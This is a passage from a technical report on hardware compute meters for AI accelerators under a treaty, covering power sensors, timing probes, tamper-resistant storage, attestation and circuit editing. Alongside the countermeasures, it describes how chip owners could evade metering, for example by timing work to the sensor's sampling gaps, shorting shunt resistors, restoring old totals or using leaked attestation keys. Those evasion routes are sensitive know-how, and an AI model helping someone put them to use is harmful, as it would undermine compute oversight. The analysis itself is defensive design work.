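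The sensors also miss much of a GPU's power use. Yang and colleagues alternated heavy work with idle periods and compared the pattern with the sensor's output. They found that the A100's sensor updates every 100 milliseconds but averages power over only 25 of them, so it does not measure the GPU's power for 75 per cent of the time. The H100 does the same when software requests "instant" power. Its default reading is a one-second average, which Yang and colleagues describe elsewhere as a running average of the instant readings. If so, it would have the same gaps.

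The GH200, which combines an H100-generation GPU with a CPU, did worse. Its power readings covered 20 of every 100 milliseconds of GPU activity, and its "instant" GPU reading also included the CPU's power.

Over a full day of steady training, an A100's sensor takes 864,000 of these samples, and the gaps should make little difference. Workloads that change at regular intervals can cause larger errors. When Yang and colleagues ran a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds on the A100, the standard deviation of the energy error reached 30 per cent. Inserting 25-millisecond delays to shift the pattern reduced it to below 5 per cent.

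An owner could try to exploit the gaps by running the chip only while the sensor is not sampling. The chip could then do up to three-quarters of its normal work and appear idle. Yang and colleagues point out that users cannot control when sampling starts, but an owner who could see the readings might find the right moment by trial and error.

Short programs are especially hard to measure. Running each of nine common workloads once and trusting the sensor gave an average energy error of 39 per cent. Yang and colleagues reduced this to 4.9 per cent by repeating the programs, adding delays and discarding the first readings. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that researchers have had to lengthen their test programs by several orders of magnitude to collect enough samples. Even a sensor that averages over one millisecond can be too slow. In *FinGraV* (2024), the energy error was 20 per cent for a large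 matrix multiplication and 80 per cent for one much shorter than the averaging window.

A sensor on the board is also easy to tamper with. Yang and colleagues mention that some overclockers short-circuit the shunt resistor so that the GPU can exceed its power limit. This makes the sensor read low, which would help an owner hide computation.

### Estimating power on the die

A chip can also estimate its power from its own internal signals. Xie describes a system called APOLLO that does this for the Neoverse N1, a server processor core designed by Arm. The core has more than 500,000 signals, and APOLLO's software searches for a small set whose switching best predicts total power. It gives each selected signal a weight. In every clock cycle, the on-chip circuit adds the weights of the signals that switched:

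estimated power = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₅₉x₁₅₉

Here x is 1 if a signal switched and 0 if it did not, so the circuit needs no multipliers. The version in the formula monitors 159 signals.

Xie chose the signals using about 300 small programs from a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates. The tests used 12 other programs, handwritten by processor designers. The typical error for a single clock cycle was 9.4 per cent, but the average estimate over the whole test was within 0.6 per cent of the reference. The average matters most for a compute meter, which needs to measure energy over hours rather than individual cycles.

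APOLLO's circuit takes 0.2 per cent of the core's gate area, or less than 0.5 per cent including the circuitry that carries signals to it, and adds 0.9 per cent to the core's power. According to Xie's comparison, earlier estimators of this type took 1.5 to 20 per cent of the area. APOLLO's overhead is still high compared with that of dedicated operation counters.

The accuracy figures come from simulation. Xie used a commercial 7 nm process for the design but checked the estimates against power-analysis software, not a physical chip. The model also leaves out leakage and treats the supply voltage as constant, so it would miss some of the variation in a real GPU. A GPU version would need its own signals and weights, and probably a copy of the circuit in each multiprocessor.

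An estimator like this would not be fully independent of a compute meter, because both rely on signals from the same chip. If the designers left out an arithmetic pipeline, both might miss it. The estimator could be more useful for checking the board's power sensor. If an owner short-circuited the shunt, the sensor's reading would fall while the on-die estimate stayed the same.

### Converting a day's energy into FLOP

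Suppose an owner declares that an H100 spent a day on 16-bit training, and the power sensor shows an average of 600 watts. Over 86,400 seconds, this is 5.2 × 10⁷ joules, or 14.4 kilowatt-hours. Suppose also that the evaluator has run similar training on this model of GPU and found that it uses 1.5 picojoules per executed FLOP, including the energy for memory. An H100 drawing 600 watts at 40 per cent utilisation would use about that much. The estimate is then

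5.2 × 10⁷ J ÷ (1.5 × 10⁻¹² J/FLOP) ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The uncertainty comes from several places:

| Source of error | Allowance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power sensor | ±5% | Yang and colleagues |
| Differences between chips | ±3% | Gregersen and colleagues |
| Data, clock speed, temperature and software | ±10% | Assumption for declared 16-bit training |

If these errors are independent, they combine to √(5² + 3² + 10²), or about 12 per cent, so the chip probably performed between 3.1 and 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A meter that reported 2.8 × 10¹⁹, a fifth below the estimate, would justify an inspection. A meter that read 10 per cent low would pass, and the same shortfall on 100,000 such chips could hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over about a month.

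Better sensors would not help much. Calibrating every sensor and chip would remove the first two errors but lower the total only from 12 to 10 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent is the assumption that most needs testing. The student project on a Jetson board had an average error of 4.5 per cent, which suggests that a smaller figure may be possible when the experimenter controls the software.

The result is much weaker if the owner might have lied about the workload. The chip could have used 8-bit arithmetic at half the energy per operation, with data that cut the power by another 38 per cent. Each FLOP would then take about 0.47 picojoules, and the same energy would be enough for 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than three times the estimate. An H100 running at its peak 8-bit speed all day would perform 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the power reading lowers the upper limit by only about a third.

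Energy use also sets no useful lower limit on the FLOP count, because a chip answering users' questions spends much of its time fetching the model from memory and can use a great deal of energy per FLOP. If a meter missed half of a training run, the owner could say that the chip had been doing inference for part of the day. The energy reading alone could not disprove this, though a record of memory traffic might.

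The same problem affects proposals to monitor whole data centres. Ansari reports that inspectors could estimate a site's FLOP from its electricity use, but could not tell from power alone whether it was training AI or running other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of training would raise a false alarm.

### Timing probes

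Monfared and colleagues use a different method for cases where the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it. A remote challenger sends the GPU a task and measures how long the answer takes. Other work on the chip competes with the task and slows it down. The researchers built four kinds of task, each of which stresses a different part of the GPU.

In a **hash puzzle**, the GPU searches for an input whose hash, a short number computed by scrambling the input, falls below a target value. The search takes many guesses and a lot of memory, but the challenger can check the answer with one calculation. On a T4 GPU, running a small language model at the same time slowed the puzzles moderately, and a larger model slowed them more.

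Solving times vary widely by chance. They follow an exponential distribution, so their standard deviation equals their mean. Averaging 20 solutions, roughly the minimum that Monfared and colleagues recommend, leaves a standard error of about 22 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent would take 10,000 solutions.

In a **sequential delay function**, the GPU squares a large number repeatedly. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot speed up the calculation. Monfared and colleagues ran up to 256 of these chains side by side on the T4, and the times were far more consistent than those of the hash puzzles. The chains run on the general-purpose units, so their timing changes mainly with other work on those units, and they detect tensor-core activity poorly.

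**Matrix multiplication** is the task closest to AI training. An H100 multiplies pseudorandom 32,768 × 32,768 matrices until a hash of the result meets a target, and the challenger checks the product with five rounds of Freivalds' algorithm. Each multiplication takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, or at least 0.07 seconds at the H100's 16-bit peak. Running a language model at the same time slowed the task, and larger models slowed it more. The number of attempts depends on luck here too, so the times follow an exponential distribution.

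**Memory residency.** The challenger fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a calculation that uses it. If the owner has moved the data to the host computer to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 tests, this took more than 350 milliseconds longer, and the challenger could still tell the two cases apart from a remote location. A 72-billion-parameter language model did not fit beside the test data, and the delay showed that some of the data had left the GPU's memory.

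In ten-minute tests, Monfared and colleagues found that the three computing tasks noticeably increased power and memory use and slowed the language models. The memory test, which ran at random intervals of up to two minutes, had a negligible effect on power and speed. But it permanently occupies 60 gigabytes, three-quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100, which would be a heavy burden for most customers.

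Monfared and colleagues call their results heuristic indicators and say that the tasks do not prove correct execution. They did not measure how often the tests would wrongly flag an honest owner or miss a dishonest one, and they leave the choice of thresholds for each type of hardware to later work.

None of the tasks produces a FLOP count either. A slow answer suggests another program is using the chip, but it does not show how many operations that program performed. The tasks may be more useful for checking a claim that a chip is idle. If a treaty required some GPUs to stop work, an inspector could have them multiply matrices at full speed for a few minutes, which would leave little capacity for anything else during the test. The owner could still resume training afterwards, so the tests would have to be frequent or unpredictable.

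The owner could also let a different GPU answer. Monfared and colleagues add a numerical fingerprint to the memory test that identifies the model of GPU, but it cannot distinguish two GPUs of the same model. They consider this acceptable for their purposes. It would be a serious problem for checking a particular meter, because an idle H100 could answer for a busy one. A signature from the chip's own key could solve this problem, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip's security hardware, and the timing approach was meant to avoid the need for that trust.

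### Combining the checks

The tests with known workloads are by far the most accurate, while power and timing can provide evidence after the chip has left the laboratory. This affects which faults each check would find:

| Fault | Known workloads | Power | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight for one number format | Yes, exactly | Only if the error is large | No |
| Pipeline without a counter | Yes, if a test uses that pipeline | Only if it does much of the work | No |
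| Meter altered after certification | Only on a repeat test | Above roughly 12% for a declared training run | No |
| Supposedly idle chip in use | No | Yes, if the sensor is honest | Yes, during the test |

A verifier could compare every meter's daily count with the chip's energy use and reserve more expensive tests for counts that do not match. For those, an inspector would visit the chip, connect an external power meter and rerun the known multiplications. If the count was correct and the board sensor agreed with the external meter, the inspector would next check the owner's description of the workload.

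## Keeping the total when the chip loses power

The counting registers and the controller's running total are stored in ordinary logic and SRAM (static random-access memory), which lose their contents without power. Even a meter that passes all these checks therefore needs a copy of the total in non-volatile memory.

The owner could also put an old total back. Suppose the owner copies the contents of the meter's memory on 1 March and restores them on 31 March. The total would then omit the work done between those dates. Encrypting or signing the stored value would not prevent this, because the old value was also encrypted or signed by the chip and would still be accepted as genuine. The storage therefore has to act as a monotonic counter, meaning that its value can never decrease.

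Foundries do not offer flash memory, the kind in USB sticks and most microcontrollers, on the same die as 5–7 nm logic, although O'Gara and colleagues name it as a likely place to keep the counter. Storage therefore depends more on the manufacturing process than any other part of the meter does.

### Where embedded flash stops

Flash holds each bit as electric charge trapped inside a special transistor, and writing it takes a much higher voltage than logic circuits use. Adding flash to a chip requires 12 or more extra masks, the patterned plates used to print the chip's layers, according to SemiWiki's *32Mb Embedded STT-MRAM in ULL 22nm CMOS Achieves 10ns Read Speed*. Semiconductor Digest reports that the memory industry broadly agrees that 28 and 22 nm will be the last nodes with embedded flash, for economic rather than fundamental reasons. Lammers (2019), writing for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries,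 also mentions power use and the difficulty of shrinking the memory cell.

Two newer types of memory, magnetoresistive (MRAM) and resistive (RRAM), are replacing it. MRAM stores a bit as the direction of magnetisation in a thin layer, and RRAM stores it as high or low electrical resistance. MRAM sits in the metal wiring above the transistors and needs only two to five extra masks.

Neither RRAM nor MRAM has reached production at 5–7 nm. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists RRAM in volume production at 40, 28 and 22 nm, with a 12 nm version qualified for consumer products and a 6 nm version in development. Its 16 nm MRAM has passed qualification for cars, and 12 and 5 nm versions are in development.

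Samsung has the same goal, and planned 8 nm MRAM by 2026 and 5 nm MRAM by 2027 (Samsung, 2023). It has since finished developing the 8 nm process, according to MRAM-Info's *Samsung Electronics finalized the development of the world's first 8nm MRAM process*. Semicon Leaders Asia's *SEMIFIVE and ICY Tech Achieve Tape-Out of 8nm eMRAM-Based Edge AI SoC* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two companies sent the design of a small AI chip with this memory to be manufactured.

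Samsung's 5 nm MRAM is less certain. *Samsung reportedly moves closer to 5nm-class MRAM as TSMC advances its roadmap* (Wang, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper's report that Samsung has the key technology for a memory cell, but that is still well short of having a production process. MRAM-Info gives two dates for the start of production, the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. The later date fits Samsung's own plan and DIGITIMES's *Samsung scales MRAM to 8nm, setting 5nm showdown with TSMC in 2027*.

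| Memory | Most advanced node in production or qualified | At 5–7 nm in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded flash | 28/22 nm | None |
| RRAM | 12 nm (TSMC, consumer grade) | 6 nm in development |
| MRAM | 16 nm (TSMC); 8 nm process developed (Samsung) | 5 nm in development |
| Antifuses | 3 nm | Available |
| SRAM | All current nodes | Available, but loses its contents without power |

Even if 5 nm MRAM arrives on time, it may be a poor fit for a meter. A GPU maker would have to add masks to every wafer just to store six 80-bit totals, or 60 bytes. The extra cost would make more sense if the chip also used MRAM for something else.

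### How often the meter has to save

A meter that saves its total every hour makes 5 × 365 × 24 = 43,800 writes in five years, and one that saves daily makes 1,825. With hourly saves, a power cut could erase the record of at most one hour of 16-bit work, which is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at an H100's peak. Hiding a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 2.8 million such losses, so accidental power cuts are not a serious threat to the total.

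Deliberate restarts are a problem because an owner could restart every chip after 59 minutes, just before its hourly save. The cluster would lose some time restarting and reloading the model, but none of its work would be added to the permanent total. O'Gara and colleagues warn designers to consider this kind of adversarial timing. Saving more often makes it less practical, but each type of storage limits how often the meter can save.

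### Burning antifuse bits on the die

Antifuses are the main non-volatile memory available at 5–7 nm. To write a bit, the chip applies a high voltage that breaks down a thin insulating layer and leaves a permanent conducting path. Chips use antifuses mostly for small, fixed data such as encryption keys and calibration settings. The supplier eMemory has qualified its antifuse memory on TSMC's N6 process, part of the 7 nm family, and has announced the same for N5 (eMemory, 2023). Synopsys also offers antifuse memory proven in silicon on N5.

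The simplest antifuse counter burns one bit for each step, so the count is the number of burned bits. Nobody can restore a burned bit, and burning extra ones only raises the reading. O'Gara and colleagues think this method, called unary counting, is probably practical only for rare events such as licence activations. Petrie allows 2,000 bits to cover a new licence every day for five years.

Unary counting could also work for compute if each bit stood for a large batch of operations. According to eMemory (2025), its antifuse memory on a 3 nm process holds up to 4K × 40 bits, or 163,840. If a 5 nm chip had as many, they could cover five years at an H100's 16-bit peak in steps of

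1.56 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 163,840 ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

or about 16 minutes of work. For 8-bit arithmetic, each step would have to be twice as large. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chip would burn only about 65,500 of the bits in five years.

The bits would take up little space. Even if each were ten times as large as a 5 nm SRAM cell, which measures about 0.021 square micrometres, all 163,840 would fit in 0.034 of the H100's 814 square millimetres. The circuits that burn them would add to this. Lee explains in eMemory's article *Optimal OTP for Advanced Node and Emerging Applications* that thinner insulators at 5 and 4 nm make it harder to build the charge pump, which generates the high voltage. Its transistors have to be larger to withstand that voltage.

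Petrie notes that an owner might also disable the high-voltage source, which would stop the count from rising. The meter should therefore read back each bit after burning it. If the burn failed, the meter could report a fault, but a restart would erase the warning. Having the chip block matrix work until the burn succeeded would be safer, but it would give the meter a limited off-switch, which some governments might not accept.

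A basic unary counter also combines all number formats into one total. Three extra bits per step could identify the format, which would leave room for 40,960 steps, each representing about 64 minutes at that format's peak rate. Detailed totals fit more easily in memory that the meter can rewrite.

### A separate flash chip

Accelerator boards already carry flash chips for firmware, and another small one would add little to the price of the board. Frequent updates can wear out flash, as O'Gara and colleagues say, but adding new records instead of overwriting the old one each time greatly reduces the wear. Manufacturers typically rate such chips for about 100,000 erasures of each sector. A record containing six 80-bit totals and a 32-byte authentication code takes 92 bytes, so a 4-kilobyte sector holds 44 of them before the chip has to erase it. Hourly saves would need about 1,000 erasures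 in five years, and saves every minute about 60,000.

The owner can remove or rewrite the memory chip. PCs and phones guard against the same problem by using flash with replay protection. The flash chip has its own counter, which only goes up, and shares a secret key with the processor. To save a value, the processor sends it with an authentication code calculated from the key. To read the value back, the processor sends a fresh random number, as a verifier does when requesting a reading, so a device spliced into the wires cannot answer with an old message. The flash chip's counter also has a write limit, which the designer would have to check against the save interval.

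Antifuses on the accelerator could provide the replay protection instead, so ordinary flash would be enough. The meter would burn a bit for each batch of work and another at every start, and each flash record would include the number of burned bits. If the owner restored a record from before the last start, its number would be too low and the meter would reject it. If the owner destroyed the flash chip, the antifuses would still hold a rough total, slightly too high because it would include the bits burned at each start.

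### A memory die in the same package

An accelerator's package already contains several pieces of silicon, including stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a manufacturer could add a small MRAM die made on an older process. Ameya360's *Embedded Flash Scaling Limits* describes a similar arrangement for microcontrollers, in which the microcontroller and a flash chip share a package when a single die cannot hold both.

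TSMC's 22 nm MRAM lasts for a million writes, according to SemiWiki, and retains data for ten years at 150 °C. The meter could therefore save its total about every 2.6 minutes for five years, even if it always wrote to the same cells. TSMC reports that fewer than one in a million of its 16 nm chips fail after a million cycles, so the expected number of failures in a fleet of 100,000 would be below 0.1.

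The wires between the dies are much harder to reach than those on a circuit board, but a treaty verifier would still want the dies to authenticate their messages to each other. The main cost would be designing and testing a new die and package. The new die could also hold the processor that adds up and signs the counts, so the same spending would cover more of the meter.

### SRAM with a battery

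A battery can keep SRAM powered while the chip is off. SRAM has no practical write limit, so the meter could save the total every second. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a battery inside the enclosure that lasts through restarts, shipping and storage, though they intend it mainly to power active monitoring. A typical coin cell holds about 225 milliamp-hours, enough for an average current of 5 microamps over five years. Transistors made on an advanced process leak current, so a small chip made on an older, low-leakage process might meet this limit more easily.

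Battery-backed SRAM loses the total when the battery dies, which can happen if a chip sits in a warehouse too long, whereas an antifuse counter that stops working keeps its last value. A designer could keep the signing key in the same SRAM, so that anything that erased the total would also erase the key and leave the chip unable to sign a false total. But then every dead battery would look like tampering. A battery makes more sense in an enclosure that already needs one for its tamper sensors.

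### A remote server

Alternatively, the verifier's server could store the total. The chip would send its signed total to the server at regular intervals and request the latest value after each restart. The server's signed reply would need the same protection against replay.

The server has no practical write limit, and 100,000 chips each sending one 300-byte reading a day would send only 30 megabytes. The cost comes from running the server and keeping the connection open. If the owner ran the server, the owner could return an old total with a valid signature, so the verifier would have to run it, or several parties could keep copies. A data centre isolated from the internet would need someone to carry the messages in and out.

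### Choosing the storage

Suppliers rarely publish prices for these parts, so the costs in this table are qualitative. The write figures are based on hourly saves for five years, except in the antifuse row.

| Storage | Writes and limit | Added cost | Secure link | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifuses | Up to 163,840 bits, each burned once | Small area and a licence fee | On the same die | Owner may disable the high voltage |
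| Separate flash | About 1,000 of 100,000 erasures | Cheap extra part | Shared key, with replay protection | Owner can remove or damage it |
| MRAM in the package | 43,800 of 1 million writes | New die and package design | Shared key over internal wires | Development effort |
| Battery-backed SRAM | No practical limit | Battery and its upkeep | On the same die or in a sealed enclosure | Flat battery erases the total |
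| Remote server | No practical limit | Server and connection | Signed messages with random numbers | Depends on regular contact |

For a new 5–7 nm chip, it is probably best to store a rough total in antifuses, so that nobody can lower it, and the detailed totals in ordinary flash. Both technologies are available now. Daily signed readings would also give the verifier a copy of the totals. A firmware meter on an H100 already in use would have to rely on flash and the verifier's copy, unless the chip has enough spare fuses.

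### Saving the last few minutes

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways for the meter to account for work it has not yet saved when the power fails. It can use energy stored in a capacitor to save the total one last time, or it can round the total up when the chip restarts.

The capacitor only has to power the controller and the memory. If they drew 100 milliwatts for 5 milliseconds, they would use 0.5 millijoules. A capacitor of C farads discharging from 3.3 to 2.7 volts supplies ½C(3.3² − 2.7²), or 1.8C joules, so about 280 microfarads would be enough. Such a capacitor is cheap and less than a centimetre across. The meter needs a separate power supply because a 700-watt accelerator would use up 0.5 millijoules in less than a microsecond. If the controller collects the counts once a second, the final save would miss at most about a second of work.

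An owner could remove the capacitor, so the last save may fail when the power is cut. To allow for this, the meter rounds up at each start by adding the most work the chip could have done since the last successful save. With hourly saves on an H100, that is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Cutting the power early can then only raise the total.

Honest owners would pay for this with an overcount. At 40 per cent utilisation, a restart at a random moment erases half an hour of work on average, which is equal to 0.2 hours at peak speed. The meter adds a full hour at peak speed, so it overcounts by 0.8 hours at peak, or two hours of normal work. As a share of the work done, the overcount depends on how often the chip restarts:

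| Time between saves | One restart a month | One restart a week | One restart a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.14% |
| One hour | 0.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| One day | 7% | 29% | 200% |

The figures would more than double if the meter counted lost work at the faster 8-bit rate, which might be necessary when there is no record of the format the chip was using. It would be better to record unexplained restarts separately, so that the measured totals stay exact and the verifier can decide what to add.

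Burning an antifuse bit before each batch of work, instead of after, would also reduce the overcount. After a sudden power cut, the meter would count the interrupted batch as finished. With 16-minute batches, each restart would wrongly add an average of eight minutes' work at peak speed to the total, or about 0.2 per cent for a chip that restarts weekly. An idle chip would burn no bits except at startup.

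The two remedies work well together. The last save before a shutdown would include a mark showing that it was complete. If the mark was there at the next start, the meter would continue from the exact total; otherwise it would round up. An honest owner would see no overcount after most shutdowns, but would lose compute allowance if the capacitor was broken or missing.

Power could also fail during a save. A meter that combines flash and antifuses should write the new flash record first and then burn the matching antifuse bit. If the power failed between those steps, the record's number would be one higher than the number of burned bits, and the meter could accept the record and finish the burn at the next start. If the meter burned the bit first, an accidental power cut between the steps would leave an outdated record that looked like an attempt to restore an old total.

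### Bit errors, ageing and replaced parts

One misread bit changes a unary counter's total by a single step, while an error in the highest bit of an 80-bit binary total could change it by half the counter's range. Binary records therefore need error-correcting codes, and the meter should keep the previous record until it has checked the new one.

Error correction is awkward for unary counting in antifuses because the check bits depend on all the data bits in a word. They would have to change every time another bit burned, and a burned antifuse cannot be reset. The automotive version that Lee describes has spare connections for error correction, but this method suits data written all at once. A unary counter could instead burn three bits for every step and take a majority vote. An array of 163,840 bits would still provide 54,613 steps, each representing 48 minutes of operation at peak speed.

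Lee says that antifuses do not deteriorate no matter how often a chip reads them, but this is a supplier's claim about its own product. The circuits that burn new bits are a more obvious concern, because they must keep working for as long as the meter counts. Flash and MRAM can gradually lose stored data, but every save writes fresh data, so this matters mainly for chips that stay switched off for years.

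Replacing a failed memory chip is harder, because a repair looks the same as an attack. A new flash chip starts with an empty record, which is what a cheating owner would want. The accelerator should accept a new chip only with the verifier's signed approval, which would include the last reported total. A cluster of 100,000 chips with a hardware failure every half hour would have about 17,500 failures a year. If one in a hundred affected the meter's storage, the verifier would have to approve about 175 replacements a year. Antifuses on the accelerator would preserve the rough total when technicians replace the flash.

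When an accelerator fails, its total may become unreadable. The verifier would keep the last signed reading and require proof that the chip was out of use, because otherwise an owner could declare working chips broken and keep using them.

### Designs that start from zero

A chip can avoid storing a total by starting from zero each time it powers on, as Petrie's security blocks do with their usage allowance. An owner who cuts the power in that design loses any remaining allowance. If a meter reset the same way, the owner could erase the recorded usage by cutting the power.

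A meter that starts from zero each time the chip powers on could still report the work done since then, and the verifier could add up the reports. But the count of any work done after the last report would be lost when the chip lost power. An owner could also use a chip for a week without reporting and claim that it had been in storage, since the chip would have no record of that work after a restart.

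An antifuse counter that recorded only the number of starts would reveal the missing session, and 2,000 bits would allow more than one start a day for five years. The verifier would know that the chip had run but not how much work it had done, and would have to count the whole gap as if the chip had run at peak speed. For an H100, a missing week would add 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic to the total, even if the owner had switched the chip on for only five minutes.

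## Protecting the count from the chip's owner

An owner who can't lower the stored total may still be able to falsify the count before it reaches the memory or after it leaves. The owner has the chip and its server, and has years to study both, so the verifier needs to know what it is trusting at each step between the counter and its own records.

### From the counter to the verifier

The counts travel by wire from the tensor cores to a secure processor, a small computer on the chip that runs none of the owner's programs. If other software can use the same wires, it may be able to change a count before the processor signs it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the data passing between components needs securing as well as the components themselves. The simplest protection is to give the meter its own wires on the same die. If the secure processor sits on a separate die, the two dies should authenticate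 their messages, and neither should work if the other is replaced.

Secure boot proves only that the manufacturer signed the secure processor's firmware, and the manufacturer could sign a version that undercounts. Attestation reduces this risk. An attestation is a chip's signed statement about itself, and it usually includes a hash, or fingerprint, of the running firmware. The verifier can compare this hash with the hash of a version auditors have read. Nvidia's firmware is closed-source, so outside auditors would need special access. A chipmaker could instead build the secure processor from a published design. Ansari mentions OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware.

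Sometimes the manufacturer is also the owner. Amazon and Microsoft design the Trainium and Maia accelerators and run them in their own data centres, so they would write and sign the firmware that measures their own computing. For these chips, the regulator would have to audit the circuit design and approve each firmware version, perhaps by adding a second signature that the chip checks at startup.

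O'Gara and colleagues consider it safer for the chip to generate its own private key than for the factory to copy one in, because anyone who kept a copy could sign false readings on an ordinary computer.

The verifier also needs a registry that matches every public key to a chip and its owner. If the registry is incomplete, an owner can report on some chips and leave out the rest. The registry must exclude keys that have no chip behind them, since software holding such a key could report low counts in place of a real chip. An inspector can check for such keys by disconnecting a chip from the network and having it sign a random number.

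| Link | What the verifier has to trust | What the H100 has |
|---|---|---|
| Wire | Nothing alters a count before the chip signs it | Counters that a privileged host can reset |
| Firmware | The chip runs code that auditors have read | Secure boot; closed-source firmware |
| Device key | Only this chip holds the key | Keys fused into the chip at manufacture |
| Attestation | The signed report is fresh and includes the count | Signed reports on identity and firmware, but no sealed usage log |
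| Registry | Each key belongs to one real chip with a known owner | Nvidia's certificates for its own chips |

### What Nvidia designed the H100's security to resist

Nvidia built these features for cloud computing, where a customer runs private work on someone else's machine. In confidential computing mode, the H100 acts as a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose contents the rest of the computer cannot read or change. This protects the customer's data from the cloud company and other customers. According to Ansari's summary of the RAND report, a second TEE in the server's main processor checks the GPU's attestation before the customer relies on it.

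A meter's verifier cannot rely on a processor in the owner's server, so it should check the signature on its own computer.

According to Monfared and colleagues, Nvidia explicitly places advanced physical attacks outside the scope of confidential computing. It also excludes side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from signs such as power use or timing. The RAND report, as quoted by Ansari, says the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". These limits are reasonable for a cloud service, where the cloud company guards the building. But a meter has to be protected from the chip's owner, who employs the guards, so the same limits leave a serious gap.

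Ansari is also concerned that the H100's confidential mode did not support workloads spread over several GPUs. Nvidia says its Blackwell generation extends the protection to NVLink traffic. The lack of multi-GPU support matters less for metering than for proving what a training run did, since each chip can sign its own total and the verifier can add them up.

### What broken TEEs mean for a meter

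Researchers have repeatedly broken the TEEs in server processors. Ansari lists several successful attacks on Intel's SGX and calls SGX's history "cautionary", and Monfared and colleagues add attacks on AMD's equivalent. Some of these attacks needed only software, while others needed physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers with physical access obtained attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. In February 2026, Monfared and colleagues reported that others had demonstrated practical, low-cost breaks of the H100's confidential computing.

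When an attestation key leaks, a signature made with it no longer proves where a statement came from. A cloud customer might then send private data to a machine that only appears to be secure. The owner of a metered chip could use the leaked key to sign any total on any computer. The antifuses would still hold the true count, but the verifier would not see it until an inspector read the chip directly.

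These failures are a reason not to run the meter inside a general-purpose TEE that also runs the owner's programs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a secure meter and a simple cryptographic module may be enough. Small modules are easier to check, and some parts may be simple enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification.

The verifier also needs a plan in case someone breaks the meter. If every chip has its own key, a stolen key lets an attacker falsify only that chip's readings, but a repeatable attack would work on every chip of that model. New firmware may fix a software flaw, but a flaw in the circuits lasts until the owner replaces the chip, and O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of about three years. In the meantime, the verifier would have to rely more on power measurements and visits.

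### Three classes of adversary

Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and divides adversaries into three classes. Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties, and mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-resourced non-state groups can also measure side channels or disturb a chip's voltage to cause errors. States have laboratories that can open chips and alter their circuits, and may be able to plant a backdoor during design or manufacturing.

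The commercial class may be more capable than this suggests. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Rebuilding a circuit board is far easier than altering a chip, but this was still physical work done on an industrial scale for money. Owners have also defeated software restrictions, such as Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining. A cloud company that designs its own accelerators could plant the kind of backdoor that Ansari associates with states.

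Ansari considers Petrie's security blocks vulnerable to the middle class of attacker, because such small circuits leave little room for protection against side channels and voltage attacks. Petrie's main design has no secret to leak through side channels, because it checks signatures with a public key. A meter needs a private key to sign its readings, and side channels could leak that key, so in this respect a meter is harder to protect than an off-switch. However, one secure processor per chip can have much stronger protection than thousands of tiny blocks.

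The table gives a judgement on each design, based partly on Ansari's analysis. The security blocks do not produce a reading, so for them "holds" means that the chip stays locked without a licence.

| Design | Commercial | Well-resourced non-state | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted counters | Holds if the owner cannot reset them or replace the firmware | Probably fails | Fails |
| Dedicated counters and secure processor on the die | Holds | Uncertain; depends on protection of the key | Needs seals and inspection |
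| FlexHEG | Holds | Probably holds if the enclosure works | Needs inspection |
| Security blocks | Holds | Probably holds, if voltage attacks fail on most blocks | Resists changes to individual chips, but not a backdoor in the design |

How much an adversary minds being caught matters as much as its resources. O'Gara and colleagues use a classification by Aarne and colleagues with three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly fear discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they don't care who finds out. A state that secretly cheats on a treaty has the best laboratories but still has to hide what it does with them, which gives the verifier some leverage.

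### Can anyone edit a 5 nm circuit?

A chip's owner might disable the meter with a focused ion beam, a narrow stream of charged atoms that can cut a wire on a finished chip or deposit a new one. Chipmakers use this method, called circuit editing, to test a correction before paying for new masks. Petrie argues that the most common editing tools, such as those that use gallium ions, are too coarse to resolve features on processes below 7 nm.

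Shrinking chip features have made some circuit edits harder to do with gallium ion beams. Livengood and Tan (2014), in *Circuit Edit Nanomachining Study using Ne+ & He+ Focused Ion Beam*, report that over more than 20 years the smallest features shrank from 500 to 14 nm, a factor of 36, while gallium beams improved only about sixfold. The two Intel engineers concluded that this gap was steadily limiting the kinds of edit they could make. Greenzweig, Livengood and colleagues, in *Cs Ion Coldbeam Suitability for Circuit Edit and Additional Nanomachining Applications*, report that gallium tools were losing cutting precision and image quality on Intel's 10 and 7 nm processes.

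But the same team successfully edited 10 nm Intel processors with a beam of caesium ions. Intel's 10 nm process packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's 7 nm, so this result applies to the A100's generation. *Ion Microscopy, Machining, and Elemental Analysis*, by Steele, Schwarzkopf and Knuffman, whose company makes the caesium source, reports beam spots as small as 2.1 nm. The cut is wider than the spot, but the wires are also wider than the name "7 nm" suggests. The most closely spaced wires on TSMC's 7 nm process repeat every 40 nm, and those in the upper layers are much wider.

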